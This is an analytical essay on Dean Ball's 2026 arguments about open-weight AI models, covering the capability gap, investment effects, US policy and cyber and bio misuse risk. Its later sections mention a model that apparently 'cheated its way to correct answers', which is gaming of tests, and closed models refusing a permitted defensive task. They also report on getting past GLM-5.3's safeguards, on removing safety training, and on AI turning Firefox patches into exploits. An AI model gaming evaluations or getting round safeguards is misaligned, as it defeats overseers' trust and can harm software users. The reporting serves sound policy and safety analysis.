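In his March 2026 Interconnects conversation with Lambert, Ball said the world could not rely on companies releasing open models "out of the goodness of their hearts". He thought the gap between the best closed American models and the best open ones had widened, and he expected it to keep widening. The American companies had more computing power, data and talent, and they were starting to use AI to improve their own AI. Ball expected these advantages to compound and guessed that American laboratories would "really take off" over the next five years.

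Early evidence fit this view. According to dig.watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation*, the US government's AI testing center tested DeepSeek V4 in April and found it about eight months behind the US frontier. Then on July 16, the Beijing company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, which has 2.8 trillion parameters, according to the company's *Kimi K3 Tech Blog*.

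Moonshot published the weights on July 27. The download is 1.56 terabytes, according to the programmer and blogger Simon Willison (2026) in *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*. Moonshot does not call the license open source. Under the terms Willison quotes, a business that sells access to models must sign a separate agreement with Moonshot before any commercial use if it and its affiliates take in more than $20 million over 12 months.

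In Interconnects' *Kimi K3*, Lambert reported that K3 came third on Artificial Analysis's general index, second on another index and first in a public web design contest. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) relied on contests of this kind, in which people compare two models' work without knowing which model produced which. Mowshowitz rejected that headline in *On Kimi K3* because K3 does best on the kind of task these contests measure. Moonshot itself said K3 trailed Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol overall.

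Estimates of the lag varied with the method. Lambert put it at three to five months, down from six to nine. Mowshowitz thought it was at least four months and most likely six, and the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt estimated about eight from the quality of K3's initial training. K3 looked much weaker at hacking. NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) included a test of whether a model can turn a known software flaw into a working attack. Shen (2026) reported in *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* that K3 scored 32.2% overall, while the top American models averaged 76.2%.

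These numbers count against Ball's sense that the gap was already growing. Clark (2026) reports in *Import AI 465* that even before K3, Britain's AI Security Institute found leading open models four to seven months behind on narrow hacking tasks, compared with six to ten months through most of 2025. But Ball's forecast covered five years, and Mowshowitz points out that AI now improves more in a month than it used to, so an open model can trail by fewer months and still be just as far behind in ability. In December, EconoTimes' *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (2026) put Moonshot's newer model 11 to 12 points behind the top closed models on Artificial Analysis's index. Ball was probably wrong about the first half of 2026, and it is too early to judge the rest of his forecast.

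### Do open models deter investment?

Ball posted six observations about K3 on X on July 17, less than two weeks after he started at OpenAI. He called it a very good model and said distillation could not explain its performance. He also called open-weight models "inherently decelerationist" because they "deter further AI capex" (capital spending on data centers and chips).

A developer of closed models has to earn back what it spent on a model while customers will still pay extra for it. If an open model almost as good appears a few months later, any cloud company with enough hardware can sell access to it, and the closed model's developer has to cut its prices or lose customers. Lambert agreed with Ball and said that the leading laboratories then have less profit to reinvest and raise less money because investors value them less.

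Ball was talking about how fast the most capable models improve. Open models still speed up diffusion, the benefit he had stressed in January 2024. Lambert therefore accepted Ball's economic argument and welcomed slower investment. He thinks it gives people more time to solve the problems that new capabilities bring, and that cheap open models leave a few companies with less power. He still wants American companies to build the best models and expects them to.

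Kristian Stout argued in *Open Models, Closed Minds* (2026) that free substitutes need not discourage investment. Linux copied many functions of Windows and macOS, and companies then built Android and much of the cloud business on it. Stout reasoned that open models pose little threat if customers keep paying for the best models, and that if customers switch, the best models were not worth the price. He thought Ball could not claim both that the best models are valuable and that open models will eliminate the investment needed to build them.

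Ball's position is more consistent than that, because he said open models deter investment, not that they eliminate it. In a June passage that Willison (2026) quoted, he explained that laboratories earn their money in the few months after a release, before competition reduces their margins. A lead can therefore be very valuable even if it is brief. Linux is also an imperfect precedent, since thousands of contributors can improve it a little at a time, while somebody has to pay for most of a model's training before anyone can use it. Lambert made this point in March, when he said nobody had ever given away a complement (a product that helps sell another) that cost a trillion dollars to make.

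### "Full AI communism"

Ball's other economic claim caused more anger. He wrote that one probable outcome of a world dominated by open models was "full AI communism", in which the state provides AI as public infrastructure. He called this future "a dystopian hellscape" and said it was what China proposed. He reasoned that if nobody can profit from building frontier models, only governments will build them. He said that while he was in government, supposed believers in free markets had lobbied him for a federally funded data center costing at least $10 billion, so that startups could train models with a subsidy and give them away.

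Stout replied that "a commodity is not communism". Economists call something a public good when one person's use leaves no less for others and nobody can be kept from using it. Open-source software fits that definition, and private companies supply it all the time. Lambert thought the comparison was a poor one and blamed much of the reaction on Ball using the word "communism" without explaining it.

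Private companies still pay for open models. According to Scientific American's *China's open AI strategy is changing the race*, Moonshot had so little computing power that it stopped taking new subscribers three days after unveiling K3. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution explained that publishing the weights lets other companies run the model on their own hardware while Moonshot still sells subscriptions and access. The K3 license also lets Moonshot negotiate with the larger companies that sell access to the model. In the United States, Nvidia has invested about $800 million in Reflection AI, which released an open-weight model in October, according to *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026). Nvidia benefits when more people run models on its chips.

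These examples weaken Ball's claim that open models lead to state provision but don't refute it, because nobody has yet paid to train the world's best model and then given it away. Moonshot's models trail the best ones, and Lambert suspects that catching up is cheaper than leading.

Supporters of open models do ask for some public help. The July 24 industry letter that Microsoft organized calls on policymakers to expand access to computing power and invest in shared datasets and tools. Though far from communism, these requests support Ball's observation that the business case for open models is incomplete.

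### Did OpenAI change his mind?

Many critics said Ball had written the post because he now worked for OpenAI. His March conversation with Lambert is good evidence against the simplest version of this charge. He already called a world of commoditized models "really bleak" then, while working at a think tank. When they discussed sovereign wealth funds, pension funds and companies jointly paying for open models, he called this "a socialist outcome" and probably bad for the world. He also said he had always been bullish on the American closed laboratories.

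Ball's tone did change between March and July. In March, he distinguished democratic socialism from communism and spent much of the conversation on why people would want open models, including as insurance against government control. In July, he used the phrase "full AI communism" and left those reasons out. Readers also had fair reason to be suspicious because of his new job. In 2024, he had written that closed laboratories might have an economic interest in persuading the public to ban open frontier models.

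On July 18, Ball posted to correct what he saw as misreadings. He said most critics did not know his earlier work, and that he stood by both his 2024 essay and the support for open models he had helped write into government strategy. He also said frontier open models were approaching the point where he would consider them too dangerous to release. In the passages Mowshowitz quotes, Ball does not withdraw either economic claim.

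OpenAI's position was mixed. Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) reported that both companies had warned Washington about powerful open models. It also reported that David Sacks, a Trump adviser, thought such scrutiny could become regulatory capture, in which rules meant for safety protect the largest companies. An OpenAI spokesperson told Axios that Chinese progress was "not an argument against openness". According to Foundation Capital's *The U.S. should build open models, not ban them*, the industry letter began with 25 names, OpenAI and Google joined the day after its release, and Anthropic did not sign. Willison's *Open letters about AI development* (2026) counted 235 companies by August 2.

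### Ball's prediction and US policy

Ball also wrote in the July 17 post that the Trump administration would probably find it did not need to ban Chinese models. Agencies could make using them look risky through soft law, meaning advisories and guidance without the force of a statute. He imagined a Federal Reserve bulletin warning of possible backdoors, and said the warning "needn't be that well justified". Banks and other regulated companies would then avoid the models.

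Some readers took this as a proposal to protect OpenAI from a cheaper competitor. Ball had framed it as a guess, and Mowshowitz, who knows his work well, says Ball opposes a ban on Chinese models. When Sacks criticized the post, Ball replied that several federal departments had already blocked their employees from using Chinese AI on "ill-justified claims of danger". An advocate of the policy would be unlikely to describe it that way. Still, Ball called this approach the administration's "best strategy" and explained how to carry it out without scaring off the big cloud companies. His prediction was also usable advice, and he should have expected people to read it as such.

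The administration had already considered something similar in 2025, according to an Axios report that Lambert quotes. Officials discussed an advisory on threats from Chinese AI labs and harsher measures, such as making American companies liable for security breaches if they hosted Chinese models, but other officials stopped these efforts. After K3's release, the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, accused Moonshot of distilling Anthropic's Fable on an industrial scale, and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent threatened sanctions and placement on the Entity List, which restricts American exports to named companies. Stout notes that such a listing would not stop Americans from downloading a free model.

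As of mid-October, according to Zhou, the government had neither put any Chinese open-model company on the Entity List over distillation nor banned Chinese models from the commercial market. Congress was considering narrower limits. The China FIREWALL Act, introduced on October 1, would bar federal agencies from using Chinese models or buying software built on them. The Senate's defense bill would keep models from ten Chinese companies, and others derived from them, out of the Defense Department. Zhou expects such rules to discourage companies that sell to the government or work in regulated industries from using Chinese models. Ball predicted this effect, though Congress would be producing it through binding law.

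On November 16 the Commerce Department also restricted remote access to advanced American chips. Tang (2026) reports in *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* that overseas data centers serving Chinese companies must now identify their users, and that chip sales to five countries, including Malaysia and Singapore, need additional licenses. The rule makes it harder for Chinese companies to train new models, but Americans can still use the ones already published. It could give those companies another reason to publish weights, since Ball and Chan both say a shortage of computing power helped push them toward openness.

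## Misuse risk and when a model becomes too dangerous to release

Ball's critics on safety argue that as models become more capable, a single open-weight release will eventually help somebody do grave harm. People can remove the model's safeguards, and its developer cannot take the weights back.

Ball accepts nearly all of his critics' argument and has never disputed what they say about safeguards and recall. In *Open-Source AI and the Future*, written in January 2025, he expected AI to start passing human performance by the end of that year. He accepted that some open models might become too dangerous to release, and said that anyone certain about the question was "fooling you or themselves". He disagreed with his critics about whether any model had reached that point and what governments should do before one did.

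### Marginal risk

Marginal risk is the harm a release adds beyond what people could already do with other models and tools. If a model explains a hacking technique no better than textbooks and ten earlier models do, releasing it adds almost no risk. The same model might have added a lot of risk if it had come out before the others.

If closed models reliably refuse to help criminals, an open model that trails them by several months may still be the best one a criminal can use. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* reports that the nonprofit SaferAI tested GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai. GLM-5.2 was only a few months behind leading closed models on hacking and biology tasks, and it refused none of the offensive hacking or potentially dangerous biology tasks in the tests.

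When discussing Kimi K3 in July 2026, Ball wrote that he "might be fine with models presenting this level of marginal risk" being open. But marginal risk is a poor guide to a long series of releases, because each one becomes part of the baseline for the next. Each model could be only slightly more dangerous than the one before, and the last could still be far more dangerous than the first. Anyone who thinks a model can be too dangerous to release therefore also needs a limit that does not move with each release.

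### Ball's early answers

Ball's first answer, in his January 2024 essay, was to punish illicit uses of AI. He also endorsed a proposal by the writer Kevin Xu to make cloud companies verify their customers' identities, as banks do. The police could then trace a crime to whoever had rented the computers used to commit it.

This approach suits crimes such as fraud, which police can investigate afterward. It helps less against an attack so destructive that punishment comes too late. It also doesn't reach people who own their hardware or rent it from a company that ignores the rules. Ball noticed a similar problem in July 2026, when he warned that scaring big cloud companies away from Chinese models would push startups to "sketchier providers".

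Ball ended the 2024 essay by admitting that he had left out chemical and biological weapons, and promised to discuss them the following week. In the follow-up, *AI Biorisk: A Dose of Reality*, he argued that governments would find it "fiendishly difficult" to stop the spread of knowledge and software, according to a summary by the Alexander Hamilton Institute, where he was a board member. He suggested paying more attention to the physical side of making a weapon, which takes special equipment and a lot of experimentation. AI might speed up that work, but he thought it "far from clear" that AI could make the work simple enough for untrained people.

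The research available that year supported him. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (2024) reviewed studies of whether language models would give attackers information and plans, and whether specialized biological models would help them create new biological agents. It found the studies immature and often speculative, and concluded that the models of the time posed no immediate risk.

That conclusion was soon outdated. By April 2025, OpenAI thought its own models were nearing the point where they could make bioterrorist attacks substantially more likely. Ball's point about physical work has held up better. In one trial, novices doing laboratory work found YouTube more helpful than language models, though some critics thought the trial was too small to detect a real benefit. Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* stresses how hard it is to identify the obstacles to a biological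 attack, and so to tell whether AI is making one easier.

There is even less evidence about open models. Mowshowitz complained in July 2026 that he could find no standard tests of their biological risks. The closest result he found for K3 came from an OpenAI benchmark of judgment in computational biology, on which K3 beat Claude Opus and GPT-5.5. No earlier open model had scored nearly as well. Because the benchmark measures scientific skill, the result does not show that K3 could help a novice build a weapon, but it suggests that the 2024 review is no longer a reliable guide.

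Ball's advice to focus on physical constraints also needs updating as AI improves. The Washington think tank CSIS agrees in *Opportunities to Strengthen U.S. Biosecurity from AI-Enabled Bioterrorism* that governments should strengthen oversight of companies that make DNA to order. But it warns that screening orders against a list will probably stop working as AI advances, and it wants safeguards in the AI models as well.

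In November 2024, Ball wrote in *On Civilizational Triumph* that frontier AI might one day be too dangerous to publish, "but we're not there yet". He argued that models were neither useful nor dangerous enough to justify such a drastic change in policy, and that getting rid of open frontier models would leave the most powerful technology ever developed entirely in the hands of the largest corporations.

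Two months later, he argued that society would have to become more robust against AI-enabled threats, partly by using AI, including open models, for defense. He called this "an incomplete answer" and expected governments would also need harder policies, but did not say which. He guessed that if open models ever became too dangerous, China and most other countries would already have taken draconian measures against them.

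So far, China has not done so. When Moonshot released K3, Ball said he was surprised that the Chinese state still allowed companies to publish models this good. He thought strategic blindness about how powerful AI might become was about three-quarters of the explanation. Mowshowitz agreed that the Chinese government did not yet understand the danger, but thought publishing K3 was a reasonable gamble for a country that was behind. He expected China to clamp down hard once it changed its mind.

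### "The direction of travel is clear"

Ball ended his July 17 observations on K3 by saying that open models of its ability probably made the world "a bit more dangerous", though not enough for anyone to notice. He added that the danger would become noticeable at some point.

His correction the next day was more explicit. He quoted his "not there yet" passage, which was about 20 months old, though he dated it to more than two years earlier. He still did not think AI had reached the point the passage described, but he now thought frontier AI was approaching it and wrote that "the direction of travel is clear". He expected that, "absent a major technical safety breakthrough", publishing the weights of frontier models would soon have national security consequences that were too severe.

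Ball also predicted that governments would act sooner than he would, because they would tolerate less risk once they understood it. His example was the Trump administration, which had championed open models but now had what he called a de facto licensing regime for frontier AI. He suspected this regime would make it hard to publish a model as capable as Anthropic's Mythos. He said he did not like this but felt obliged to describe it.

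Ball had said since 2024 that he would change his mind if models became dangerous enough, so in his July statement he was applying an old condition to new evidence. But he has never said which abilities would meet that condition, except to point to Mythos as a level governments would probably not accept. He also did not say what governments should do when a model meets it. The official warnings he expected might keep banks from using Chinese models, but they would not stop a criminal who had already downloaded one.

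Mowshowitz was more worried about K3, although he also expected little to happen, most likely a modest rise in ordinary crime and mischief. In his personal judgment, there was about a 10% chance that people would regret allowing the release and about a 2% chance that it was a serious mistake. But if ten releases each carried an independent 2% chance of being a serious mistake, the chance that at least one of them was would be about 18%.

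Ball considered Mythos much more dangerous than K3 because Mythos could combine many steps of an attack and carry them out by itself, at scale. He expected an open model to reach that level by the end of 2026 unless the Chinese government intervened. He still opposed the broad ban on Chinese models that the White House was reportedly considering, and preferred to consider narrower limits, such as keeping the models out of critical infrastructure.

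### How long before open models catch up

Britain's AI Security Institute estimates in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* that open models trail closed ones by four to seven months in hacking. It based this estimate on two kinds of test. The first was a set of 70 short tasks, ranging from ones a data analyst might manage to ones that would require an expert with more than ten years' experience. Each model got five attempts at each task. GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, did about as well as the best closed models of four months earlier.

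The other test was a simulated 32-step attack on a company's network, which AISI estimated would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got as far as Claude Opus 4.5, a model almost seven months older. AISI treats this result as weaker evidence because it has fewer such simulations, and they lack the active defenders a real attacker would face. The open models were also cheaper. One long run cost about $85 with Opus 4.5, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro.

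In April 2026, when Anthropic announced Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 appeared, AISI saw some of the largest jumps in hacking ability it had recorded. If open models took four to seven months to catch up, they would reach the same level between August and November. AISI cautioned that it could not predict from its measurements whether open models would repeat these particular jumps.

Z.ai's next model, GLM-5.3, arrived at the early end of that range. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported on August 14 that the company would hold back the weights for two weeks because the model was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws. That put their release less than five months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview.

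Test results are mixed on whether GLM-5.3 matched Mythos. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* gives Z.ai's own results. GLM-5.3 scored 84.5% at finding and confirming flaws in source code, slightly ahead of the newer Mythos 5 at 83.8%, but only 54.4% at attacking hardened software, where Mythos 5 scored 78.0%. In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, Barry uses an index of hacking ability from the research group Epoch AI to place GLM-5.3 level with the best closed models of six to seven months earlier. GLM-5.3 was released in August, so that means January or February, before Mythos Preview existed.

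In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Anthropic's Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) found that GLM-5.3, like Mythos Preview, was strong at building complete attacks without human help. In their simulations, simple techniques got past its safeguards 64% to 100% of the time but failed against Claude models with safeguards. Anthropic competes with Z.ai and so has an interest in this comparison. However, GLM-5.3 also completed some multistage attacks in independent tests by the security company Irregular, as Pogorelec (2026) reports in *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers*. Together, the results suggest that an open model gained some of Mythos's most worrying abilities within five months but remained weaker against well-defended software.

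### What happened after GLM-5.3

Software companies often publish a security fix before it reaches users' computers, which gives attackers time to work out the flaw and exploit it. In *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026), researchers at Epoch AI, tested whether GLM-5.3 could do this with fixes for the Firefox browser. For about $1,000 of computing, it produced an attack that could read files on a person's computer as soon as they visited a malicious web page.

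The attack worked on all six Firefox releases from September 17 to October 26, according to *GLM 5.3 превращает исправления в уязвимости* (2026), a Russian-language account of the research. GLM-5.3 took 12 to 48 hours each time. The researchers warned Mozilla, which makes Firefox, and it fixed the vulnerability in its October 27 release. The researchers also spent about $100,000 trying a similar attack on Google's Chrome but could not get it to work.

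The Firefox result is strong evidence about what the model can do, but it doesn't show that criminals have done it. In April, the podcast host Rob Wiblin had said that Mythos would be "an actual disaster" in the hands of criminals or hostile states. Lambert replied in October that GLM-5.3 had crossed the same threshold more than a month earlier, and that there had been little public evidence of much change since. He concluded that the world would have been "more or less fine" even if Anthropic had accidentally released Mythos's weights.

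So many critical software flaws were disclosed in late October that people called it "Black October", and the Wall Street Journal reported that security teams were under strain. In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, Lambert (2026) largely stood by his argument but admitted to being nervous. He thought "fine" was the wrong word for the expensive changes that software companies would have to make. He also pointed out that an attacker using the Firefox flaw would still have to set up a malicious page and get people to visit it.

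Black October does not settle the argument about open models, because disclosures also rise when defenders find more flaws, and both attackers and defenders can use closed models. Measuring the marginal risk of GLM-5.3 would require knowing how many attacks depended on it and would have failed with the tools that already existed. Two months after its release, the public evidence did not establish that number. The absence of a visible catastrophe is evidence against the most alarming predictions, but it is little evidence against slower or hidden harm.

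### Safeguards that survive modification

Ball allowed for the possibility of a technical breakthrough, and the most useful one would be a safeguard that still works after the developer no longer controls the model. AISI notes that training a model to refuse harmful requests is not enough, because users can often undo that training. A more ambitious approach is to keep dangerous material out of the training data so the model never learns it.

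Filtering dangerous material out of training data has a discouraging record so far. The developers of Evo, a biological design model, left out data on harmful viruses, but CSIS reports that users later got around this restriction, and that Evo is one of only a handful of such models with any safeguards of this kind. Filtering can still make misuse harder, because a person who wants to restore the missing knowledge has to know what to look for and where to find it.

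Filtering is probably harder for hacking than for biology. A developer can remove material on dangerous viruses and still have a good general assistant, but, as Mowshowitz points out, finding a flaw in a program uses much the same skill as writing one. K3 is a partial exception because it codes well but is strangely weak at hacking. Mowshowitz quotes a hypothesis that Moonshot trained it partly on answers from Claude Fable, which refuses hacking tasks. Such a weakness may not last, since Z.ai's score for attacking hardened software rose from 24.4% with GLM-5.2 to 54.4% with GLM-5.3 about two months later.

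AISI thinks several methods used together could meaningfully reduce the risk of open models, though none can guarantee safety. That falls short of the breakthrough Ball had in mind.

### Open models for defense and tiered release

Defenders of open models answer that these models also help the people who protect computer systems, who need privacy and whose requests closed models often refuse. In July, David Sacks publicized a report that K3 had completed a defensive task that both Fable and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol refused. He argued that American models should be willing to do anything K3 can do. Mowshowitz replied that a filter strict enough to catch every dangerous request will inevitably block some harmless ones, although he thought Anthropic should reduce its mistakes.

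Even Fasano and colleagues, who criticized Z.ai's safeguards, agreed that GLM-5.3 could benefit defenders. But open release gives attackers the same model on the same day. Attackers can also act on a newly discovered flaw immediately, while defenders have to write a fix, test it and wait for millions of people to install it. The Firefox experiment exploited this delay.

Tiered release is a compromise that gives defenders a head start. Trusted organizations get a powerful model before the public does, and its developer publishes the weights later, or not at all if the risk remains too high. Anthropic carried out the first stage with Project Glasswing, which gave selected defenders access to Mythos Preview. Fasano and colleagues report that these defenders used it to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software. Ball suggested in 2025 that OpenAI and Anthropic publish their older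 models, which would fit a later stage because defenders would have had time to prepare for their capabilities.

Z.ai's two-week delay was a much weaker version of the same idea. The company said it would use the time to test and strengthen its safeguards, but Anthropic's researchers still got past them in most of their attempts. Two weeks is also too short for many organizations to fix their software. A longer delay would help only if competitors with similar models waited too, because one early release ends the head start for everyone. Anthropic, for example, had no control over when Z.ai would publish GLM-5.3, however long it kept Mythos from the public.
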